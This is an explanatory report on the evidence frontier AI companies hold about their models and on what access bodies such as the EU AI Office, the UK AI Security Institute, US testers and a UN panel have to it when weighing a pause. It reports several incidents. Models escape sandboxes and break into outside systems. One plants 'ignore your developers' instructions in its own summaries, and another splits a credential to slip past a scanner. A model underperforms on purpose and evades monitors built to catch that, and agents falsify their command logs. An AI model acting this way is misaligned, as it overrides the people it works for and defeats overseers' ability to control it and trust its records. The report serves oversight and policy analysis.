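# International bodies' access to evidence held inside frontier AI companies

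## What do AI developers know that a body deciding on a pause does not?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best in existence. Frontier developers test their newest models, monitor them in use and record what they find, and most of that information stays inside the company.

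Some proposals for governing AI would give an international organisation, or a group of them, the power to order or authorise a pause in AI development. That body would need to judge how dangerous the newest models are. Much of the relevant evidence is private, known only to a model's developer and anyone the developer tells.

### From training to release

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Training begins with vast amounts of text and continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for passing tests.

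OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the stages of a model's life. During research, the developer keeps the model in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from other systems. In internal deployment, the company's own staff use the model under close monitoring, for instance to write code or do research. In external deployment, the company releases the model to customers. With GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it launched in September 2026, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff may use it. Alignment is the extent to which a model does what its developers and users intend and keeps to the limits they set. Developers may also let outsiders test a model before its release, which is called pre-deployment access.

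Internal deployment can last for months. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that two months later the company's staff still had only limited access to the model, and that OpenAI had suspended this access and then restored it several weeks earlier.

The company makes the decisions at each of these steps. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the outcome.

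### What a pause decision would involve

Vitalik Buterin's essay *d/acc: one year later* (2025) contains a concrete design for a pause. Buterin, who founded the Ethereum blockchain network, would rely first on legal liability for the people who use, deploy and develop AI. In case that proves too weak, he describes a "soft pause" on hardware. Every industrial-scale AI computer would carry a chip that lets it keep running only if three international bodies all send it digital signatures each week. The same signatures would unlock every machine, so the bodies could not stop one company without stopping the others. Buterin wants the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment, to gain time.

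No international body has this power today. Because the machines would stop by default, the bodies would need evidence for a judgement every week, even when they let everything continue. And because a refusal would halt every company, evidence of a danger that one company had found in one model would have to be strong enough to justify stopping all the others.

### What the companies hold

A few outsiders, mostly national agencies and contracted testers, see part of the developers' private evidence, while a United Nations scientific panel works from published research. The table lists what the developers hold.

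| Kind of evidence | Who holds it | How soon it goes out of date | Why a company withholds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Safety and evaluation teams | Within days or weeks, as the model and the software around it change | A published test loses its value once later models train on it; poor results help rivals and critics |
| Unreleased models | The company, as weights on its own or rented servers | With each further round of training | Thieves could run a stolen copy without safeguards; rivals could imitate it |
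| Training records and computer use | The engineers who run the training; in part, the data-centre operator | Overnight, when a run starts or stops | Training methods and computing budgets are trade secrets |
| Incident logs | Safety, security and legal staff | Old entries keep their value, but the total changes daily | Lawsuits; duties to third parties whose systems a model has affected |
| Security findings | Security teams and the software maintainers they notify | When the maintainers repair the flaw | Attackers could use them |
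| Staff judgements | Individual employees and internal advisory groups | With each new model | Reputation and investors' confidence; employees also fear for their jobs |

Test results can be very detailed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of the ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Staff worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so they built a private version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. For another test, they took the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation and planted bait in the surrounding security systems to see whether a model would attack those systems instead of solving its task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol went after the bait in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra did so in none.

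OpenAI chose to publish these figures. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. OpenAI's conclusions about one model, Astra, also changed within two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company had only preliminary evidence on 18 August 2026 that Astra might reach its Critical threshold. A model at that threshold could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the threshold.

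Records of what the computers are doing may matter most to a body whose power is over computers. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. Two weeks later, OpenAI said it had stopped only some training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It had held back some larger runs for longer and restarted a large one on 28 August. Anyone relying on the headline would have had a poor idea of which machines were running, and the public learned of the restart four days after it happened.

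The escape that Heath described led to a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and drew attention to incident logs. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six further cases. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes one in which an unreleased model inserted instructions to ignore its developers' messages into the summaries it kept of its own work. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. The company also set voluntary deadlines of six business days for publishing a case that is ready for disclosure, twelve for one that needs a minor investigation, and longer for complex cases involving third parties. Under Buterin's weekly schedule, a report that took the full six business days would arrive after at least one round of signatures, and one that took twelve would arrive after at least two.

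Ten days after those disclosures, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many of them not yet public. A body deciding on a pause would learn little from that total without knowing the test conditions. Companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, some of which deliberately provoke misbehaviour, and most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm in the real world. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one experiment, where the task could not be solved inside the sandbox.

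Testing often reveals security flaws that, at first, only the developer knows about. While working through OpenAI's private benchmark, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, and the company began notifying the maintainers. The same problem arises on a larger scale with the weaknesses in internet cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 without naming the algorithms.

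Staff judgements are the least formal kind of evidence and can conflict with a company's official position. OpenAI's reporting procedure lets any employee flag a suspected case. An employee who wants an incident disclosed and is outvoted can take the matter to senior leadership, which is still inside the company.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna a couple of weeks later. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that observers expected it to be a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help.

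Before the end of the month, OpenAI staff knew that the new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, but the public did not. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that one concerned staying within the scope the user had authorised and the other concerned reporting the actions the model had taken. An outside body could then have tested GPT-6 Astra, which was on sale, and read OpenAI's description of it as the company's most aligned model to date. The tests and the description would both have suggested that each new model was better behaved than the last. That inference was wrong for GPT-6.1, and only the internal results could have corrected it.

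On 26 September, OpenAI told Mills that it was pausing training on its most capable models until it was confident it had better safeguards. An outside body could have established that the company had announced a pause, but it would have needed the training records to confirm that the pause was real or to learn which runs it covered.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had scrapped the October release, and the company confirmed it later that day. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed what the company regarded as high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. From that day, an outside body could have known the decision and the company's reasons. Those reasons are somewhat credible, because a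 company gains little by inventing a fault in its own product and giving up a launch.

These descriptions are still hard to interpret. A model that "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a near miss, while high levels of deception suggest a serious failure. To tell which it was, the body would have needed the scores, the test designs and the standard the model had to meet. It would also have needed to know what happened to the model afterwards, because a company can keep the weights after cancelling a release and go on using the model internally or train its successor from it. Jain said that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company as well as for customers, but the cancellation by itself addressed only safety for customers.

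### The unreleased models of November 2026

Two months later, the doubts had spread beyond a single model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at the two companies. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some insiders think the problem can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

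The claim about capability has public support that outsiders can check, because an Anthropic mathematician had just used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. The claim about control rests on two dozen unnamed people who talked to reporters. They are a small fraction of those who work on these models and may be more worried than their colleagues. Still, neither company disputed the main point in its published reply. OpenAI mentioned new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may slow down or hold back even if that hurts its own interests.

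A body deciding on a pause could reasonably ask which models and tests the sources had in mind because of such a report, but it could not responsibly stop the world's AI computers based on the report alone.

Mills's sources also described a debate about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Keeping them internal would make the evidence problem worse, because outside researchers learn a good deal by testing products and would have no access to the strongest models. Pre-deployment access agreements would not help if they take effect only when a company plans a release.

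### Three gaps

A company knows GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, but outsiders do not. Giving the deciding body's experts access to the scores closes this gap.

Access helps less with facts that a company could find out but has not. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted in September that the company's review of its incidents had "not been as fast as we would have liked." The dates of the six cases disclosed that month also suggest delay. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* presents them as behaviour observed in the previous six months, whereas Fried and Sabin date the earliest to the previous October. If both are right, OpenAI noticed at least one incident months after it happened, and an inspector reading the log over the winter would have found no entry for it.

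The model that disproved the geometry conjecture is a clearer case, because OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed failures that appeared once staff began to use it. In one session the model had instructions to post its results only to an internal channel. It worked for an hour until it found a hole in its sandbox, then posted them on a public website. In another, after a scanner had blocked an access credential, the model split the credential into two fragments and reassembled it while the program was running. Each step could look acceptable on its own, and many existing controls checked actions one at a time. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions. When staff replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and what they missed was of low severity. The right test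 could have revealed these failures earlier, but nobody had run it. A body that can only read existing records will miss such failures too, so it would also need the power to demand new tests or run its own.

Nobody can yet measure some of the other relevant facts, above all whether a model that behaves well under observation is aligned or has detected that it is being observed. In November, Mills's sources described internal models that hide their reasoning or produce a cover story for the people monitoring them. One researcher expected that models smarter than humans "will in fact be able to trick us successfully." OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company shelved GPT-6.1, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would amount to a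 safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI called that an aspiration because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes the same rigour hard to achieve.

Full access to OpenAI's records would not settle for a deciding body whether anyone can control the strongest models, because insiders who already have much of that access disagree about it.

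## Who outside the companies can see this evidence today?

Public bodies already see some evidence from inside the companies, but on very different terms. The European Union's AI Office has the legal power to demand documents and access to models, while the UK's AI Security Institute sees only what developers agree to show it. The US government tests models under voluntary agreements and, during 2026, influenced which foreign bodies could see American models. A scientific panel at the United Nations works from published research and has no right to company data.

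| Body | Legal right or favour | What it covers | When access comes | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Favour | Models that developers agree to submit | Usually before release | No penalty |
| US government testers | Voluntary agreements, alongside a White House policy of reviewing new models first | New frontier models from US companies | Before foreign partners receive them | No published penalty, but the government can restrict a company's exports |
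| EU AI Office | Legal right, enforceable since August 2026 | Documents, and access to a model up to the level of the developer's own staff or beyond | By a deadline in each request; lawyers dispute whether that can be before release | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Favour | Models that developers agree to provide | For Anthropic's Mythos 5, three months after selected partners | No penalty |
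| UN scientific panel | Neither | Published research | After publication | Does not arise |

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023. Its staff test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities and the risk of misuse. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that leading developers have let the institute test models before release, and Bloomberg calls the institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

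Testing before release is valuable because a developer can still change the safeguards or cancel the launch. But the arrangement depends on goodwill at every step. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that the institute is not a regulator. The committee warns that a developer cooperating by choice can still hold back a new model until its launch or keep an incident to itself. If the institute disputes the company's view that a model is safe, the company does not have to do anything about it.

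In September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. Mythos is Anthropic's line of models with strong hacking abilities, which it supplies only to approved organisations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that his staff had no access. The institute has no power to compel a developer to hand over a model.

### The US government

The US has a testing body of similar age, the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In August 2024 it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave its staff access to major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, like those in Britain.

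By 2026 the White House expected to see new models before any foreign government did. A senior official told Politico in September that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The government has not published the framework for its reviews, so outsiders do not know which models it covers, how long the reviews take or what result would make officials object to a release.

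Without a published framework, the outcome of a review is also hard to interpret. According to the same official, the aim is to make sure that US systems are secure before the companies share a model with partners. Officials could meet that aim by repairing vulnerable government networks, without checking whether the model deceives its developers or can escape from a sandbox. A body deciding on a pause therefore could not assume that a model was under control because it had gone through US review. It would need to see what the testers examined and found.

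American developers have strong reasons to cooperate, even under a voluntary agreement. In June 2026 the Commerce Department showed that it could order Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its models, and any company thinking of refusing a review would have to take that power into account.

The US government may also be getting more of the companies' incident records. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that President Donald Trump's new AI task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. This was a change of direction for Trump, who had repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements. An international body would still not see these reports unless the US government chose to share them.

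### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so an American developer could avoid these rules only by giving up its EU customers.

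Obligations for these companies began in August 2025, but the EU AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Office's powers build on one another. It can request information, then evaluate a model itself, then require the company to change its safeguards or take the model off the European market.

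Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, a request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the AI Office wants and set a deadline. It must also warn the company about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Office can obtain internal documents this way, but it depends on the company to find them and describe them honestly.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a company's model directly if the company's information is not enough to judge whether it complies with the Act. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, which is a danger large enough to affect the EU as a whole, particularly after an alert from the EU's panel of scientists. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then appoint independent experts and request access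 to the model, including its source code.

The European Commission spelled out what access means in July 2026. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it ask for the model's weights and for access to the computers that host the model. Evaluators can also ask to inspect and modify the system's state while they use it. They can have every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, and the regulation does not limit them to that. Where an evaluation requires it, the Commission can make the developer switch off any logging of the evaluators' work, which would stop the company from learning which tests they ran. The rules took effect on 10 August, according to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

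On paper, this comes close to what a deciding body would want, but it is not a permanent presence inside the company. Each request must concern a particular model and give reasons, so the Office needs to know that a model exists and have grounds for concern before it can ask to examine it.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for offences that include withholding access to a model and failing to answer a request for information. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

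Fines take time, since the Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the EU market before opening a case. The Commission can therefore already take a temporary decision on incomplete evidence, though on a much smaller scale than a worldwide pause, since the company could go on training the model and using it elsewhere.

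The Office has few people for this work. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Office sent its first round of requests to more than 30 companies, so it had roughly one evaluator per company. Pour Demain, a think tank cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

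Evidence that the AI Office obtains would not automatically reach an international body either. When the Commission opens a case that could lead to a fine, the implementing regulation generally forbids it from disclosing documents containing business secrets. The main exception lets the accused company's outside lawyers and experts see the file under strict conditions. Article 78 of the Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries under confidentiality agreements, but it does not mention international organisations. A deciding body would therefore probably need a change in the law or the developer's consent to see the evidence.

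### How the AI Office has used its powers

The Office's first test involved AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that the Commission was already discussing the incidents with both companies on 1 August, the day before it could compel them to answer.

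The first formal requests followed within the month. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August that they had gone to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*), and the Commission confirmed this on 1 September. Such requests are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

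Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission asked companies how they protected their models against security threats, whether they allowed independent testing and how they monitored models after release. It also pressed companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Risto Uuk, who leads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the requests as a first step but argued that requests alone could not enforce the Act.

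After the break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about them. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for more detail about the incidents and about whether the agents had affected any organisations in the EU. The companies had chosen how much to share voluntarily, but the Office had a legal right to insist on more.

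Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice president for technology, described the enforcement effort to the EU's scientific panel on 9 October. Part of the effort concerned whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. Five days later, in a speech in Dublin, she confirmed that the Office had begun enforcing the rules.

The October requests dealt with incidents that both companies had already made public. An earlier case raises doubts about whether the Office would learn of an incident that a company had not made public. In May 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language. Soares writes that OpenAI did not submit the incident report that the AI Act already required, as Brussels later admitted. The Office could not yet impose fines at the time. It is still unclear whether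 companies report more reliably now that it can.

Google and Meta have had similar problems to OpenAI and Anthropic. Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The model had found information online and guessed login details, apparently mistaking the companies for part of the exercise. Borak's August report also mentioned hacking incidents involving Meta models.

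By early December, nearly five months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission, the body with the strongest legal powers, had not opened a formal case. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing investigations into both companies, which could begin in December or January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. This implies that it had not yet demanded access to the companies' models over these incidents.

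### The dispute over models in testing

The agents broke out during internal tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to such tests. The Office may request access only to general-purpose AI models. Article 3(63), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, excludes from that category models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". On a narrow reading of this definition, the Office could not request access to a model still in testing.

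Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. He sees the Act as a product law, built around companies placing something on the market. An unreleased model that breaks into another company's computers does not fit easily into that scheme, because it has affected the outside world without becoming a product.

The Commission takes a broader view and told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks covers a model's whole life, from the start of its main training run until its retirement. This reading suits the purpose of the rules, because a duty that began at release could not prevent an escape during testing. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On that theory, the Commission would judge how a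 company managed the danger, even if the model never went on sale.

Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, could support either side. Under it, the obligations do not apply to a developer's own model if the model is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and if people's rights are not affected. A company could cite the first condition to defend a research model. The Commission could answer that a model that breaks into other organisations' systems no longer has purely internal effects.

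The Commission's case is probably strongest for a model that a company later releases, since the Act will eventually cover it and most of the relevant risk assessment takes place before release. It is weaker for a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI cancelled. It may be weakest for the frontier models that some people at OpenAI and Anthropic want to use only internally. If the narrow reading prevails, companies could keep their strongest models out of the Office's reach by never putting them on the market.

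Others doubt that the available penalties suit the problem. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers restricting sales one of the Act's strongest tools, but warns that a company could respond by claiming to have fixed the fault or by switching to another model. He wants regulators to specify what they can require during testing, perhaps including limits on a model's internet access. Brando Benifei, the member of the European Parliament who led its negotiations on the Act, believes the Office has the legal powers but lacks resources, expertise and political backing.

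The EU's right to examine models may not extend to the ones that matter most for a pause. Nobody can be sure until the EU's Court of Justice, where a company can contest a fine, rules on the question. A Commission spokesperson was therefore too confident in saying in September that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, through resolution 79/325. Its 40 members serve as individuals and do not represent governments. Their job is to assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI and summarise it in an annual report, which is meant to inform policy without prescribing it. Governments arranged to discuss the first report in Geneva in July 2026.

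This mandate gives the panel no right to company data. The resolution creates no inspectors, places no duty on developers to answer questions and provides no penalty for refusing. General Assembly resolutions of this kind also do not bind private companies. A developer could choose to brief the panel, but the members could not check whether it had left something out. The annual schedule also suits a broad scientific assessment better than a decision about a newly trained model.

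The EU's scientific panel is in a stronger position than the UN panel because it advises an authority that can compel companies. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that if a third of the panel's members agree, they can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, though the AI Office may refuse. The UN panel has no comparable authority to ask. The EU panel's members have signed confidentiality declarations. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, they held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped their developers' control.

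The EU, the US, the UK, Japan and South Korea also cooperate on testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Christoph explains that the network is working on common ways to test models and document the results. Common methods would make one country's results easier for another to interpret, but using them does not require anyone to share results.

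### The US government's control over foreign access

The government of the country where a developer has its headquarters can prevent the developer from sharing evidence, even if the developer is willing. The US did this twice in 2026, once through a formal order and once through a request.

In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models for all foreign nationals, on grounds of national security. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had given roughly 200 organisations a preview of Mythos after the model found thousands of software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had also released a less powerful version more widely, which it had to disable.

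Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, but for a time the agency could not examine the model. Some private companies that had tested the preview early kept their access, including Dragos, which protects industrial control systems, and the network equipment maker Cisco. Constantin concludes that the terms of the export rule, rather than merit, determined who kept access.

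ENISA got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September, through negotiation with the company. An EU spokesman announced on the 10th that the agency was testing the model, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). This was three months after the model's release to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. The Commission has had the legal power to demand access to models since August, but ENISA cannot use that power.

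Britain had the opposite experience that same month. Anthropic supplied Mythos 5.1 only to a group of US organisations and said it was working with the US government to expand access to other domestic and international partners. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the UK institute until US officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

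In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counts this as the second time within a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. Anyone could use Opus 5.5 after its launch, so the institute could still test it, though too late to influence the release. The institute could neither test Mythos 5.1 nor influence its release.

The US government had serious reasons for caution. A model that finds thousands of vulnerabilities will find some in American banks, hospitals and government networks. Each additional group with access makes it more likely that someone will leak the findings or use them in an attack. Testing in the US first gives American organisations time to fix the flaws. The official who spoke to Politico also gave a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies".

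These reasons justify a delay better than they justify leaving allies out. British and European organisations use much of the same software and need time to repair it too. The argument for secrecy is also harder to sustain when about 200 organisations have already previewed an earlier model. Above all, the UK institute was one of the few bodies outside the US that had tested unreleased frontier models. Without it, no independent body could check a conclusion that a model was safe, and other countries would have to rely on the developer and on a government with an interest in that developer's commercial success.

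On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request and that American developers could again give Britain early access. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment. If the report is right, the institute again depends on the companies' goodwill for access, and the episode shows that it depends on the administration's as well.

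An international body would be more exposed than Britain was to an order like the one in June, which applied to all foreign nationals, because most of its staff would be foreign nationals. Holding the tests at the developer's offices in California might not help, because US export rules generally treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The body would need an exemption in US law, or an agreement that the US could not suspend when the evidence became most alarming.

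The EU has not yet faced this obstacle to its legal right of access. If the Commission demanded access to a model that the US government had closed to foreigners, the developer would have to break one law or the other. It would probably obey the US government and risk a European fine, because the US can prosecute its executives and restrict all its exports. China could create the same difficulty for anyone who wanted to examine unreleased models there.

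### What British law lacks

The House of Commons committee's report, published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, six of which concern evidence. The UK has no statutory power to obtain access to models, and no independent body is responsible for verifying companies' safety claims. Developers do not have to prove that a model is safe before releasing it, or report incidents afterwards. The committee also considers that the controls on training and internal use are insufficient, as is the protection for employees who report dangers.

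The remaining four gaps are about what the government could do with the evidence. The committee wants definitions of acceptable harm, powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment, and better ways for victims to get compensation. It also asks for stronger safeguards before an irreversible release, such as publishing a model's weights. The missing definitions also limit testing, because until someone decides how much risk is acceptable, the institute can report that a model completed a dangerous task but cannot say whether that is reason enough to stop the model.

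A statutory right of access might have made a difference in September. Anthropic and OpenAI would have had a British legal duty to weigh against a White House request, which is easier to decline than an order. The right would have helped much less in June, when the Commerce Department prohibited foreign access outright.

The committee recognises this limit, noting that most leading developers have their headquarters in the US and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction. It recommends an international convention on AI safety alongside domestic legislation, and has asked for evidence on how Britain could help secure such a convention during its G20 presidency in 2027. The US and China would be the most important signatories for access to evidence, because they can order the companies to open their records or forbid them from doing so.

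## What access would let outsiders test a developer's safety claims?

A law or convention that gives outsiders access to frontier developers has to specify what they may examine, which depends on the claims they want to test. If a company claims that its public chatbot refuses to help with a certain kind of attack, anyone with a subscription can disprove it by getting the chatbot to help. If the company claims to monitor the AI agents that work on its own code, an outsider needs to see the monitoring system to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building outside reviews around such claims, with evaluators trying to verify or falsify each one. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers.

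### Five levels of access

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes three ways to examine a model. With black-box access, a tester sends requests and sees only the outputs. Grey-box access also shows the tester some of the model's internals, such as its activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. White-box access covers the weights, architecture, training data and documentation.

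These terms describe access to a model. To test claims about the company as well, outsiders also need its staff, logs and internal systems.

| Access | A claim it can settle | A claim it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | "Our safeguards stop this attack", if a tester gets past them | "The model could not do this even without safeguards" |
| Black-box testing without safeguards | "The model cannot carry out this attack", if it does | "The model failed because it lacks the ability" |
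| The right to retrain the model | "Our safeguards survive further training", if cheap training removes them | "The model has no hidden aims" |
| White-box access | "The model you tested is the one we released" | "Our monitors catch misconduct by the models we use ourselves" |
| Staff, logs and internal systems | "Our monitors cover every internal agent" | "Our methods will keep the next model under control" |

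Testing a public product works better for disproving a safety claim than for confirming one, because a single successful attack refutes the claim, but even many failed attacks may only mean that the testers lacked skill.

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters to block them. Both safeguards can hide what a model can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks, have therefore tested versions without them (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). Carrying out an attack shows that such a version has the ability, but failing doesn't show that it lacks it, because the testers may have given it poor tools or the model may have held back. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on purpose when prompted to, in ways that escaped even monitors designed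 to catch this.

The right to retrain a model reduces that uncertainty. By training the model on some correct solutions, testers can often bring out an ability it had not shown before. They can also measure how much work it would take someone who stole the weights to remove the model's refusals. But retraining changes the model, so its behavior afterwards is poor evidence of what the original was inclined to do.

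A tester who has the weights can compute their hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the file changes. If it matches the hash of the copy that serves customers, the two models are the same. White-box testers can also search a model's activations for signs that it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why examining the finished model is not enough: the model may recognise that it is being tested (known as evaluation awareness), severe risks may arise during internal use long before release, and many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model.

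Copies of a model saved during training can reveal more than the final version. Charnock and colleagues cite research on o3, a 2025 OpenAI model. During one stage of its training, the rate at which it mentioned that it might be in an evaluation rose from 2% to over 20%. A model can later learn not to state such thoughts, and a tester with only the final version might then find no trace of them.

Some faults lie outside the model. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so the monitors were much less likely to examine it. The system also missed all activity by subagents, the helpers an agent delegates work to. METR called the first flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

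Access to logs is less useful for testing safety claims if the logs are incomplete or falsified. In July and August, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, investigated the OpenAI models that had broken into Hugging Face. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. The agents had also learned to falsify the record of their own commands, which affected about 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed.

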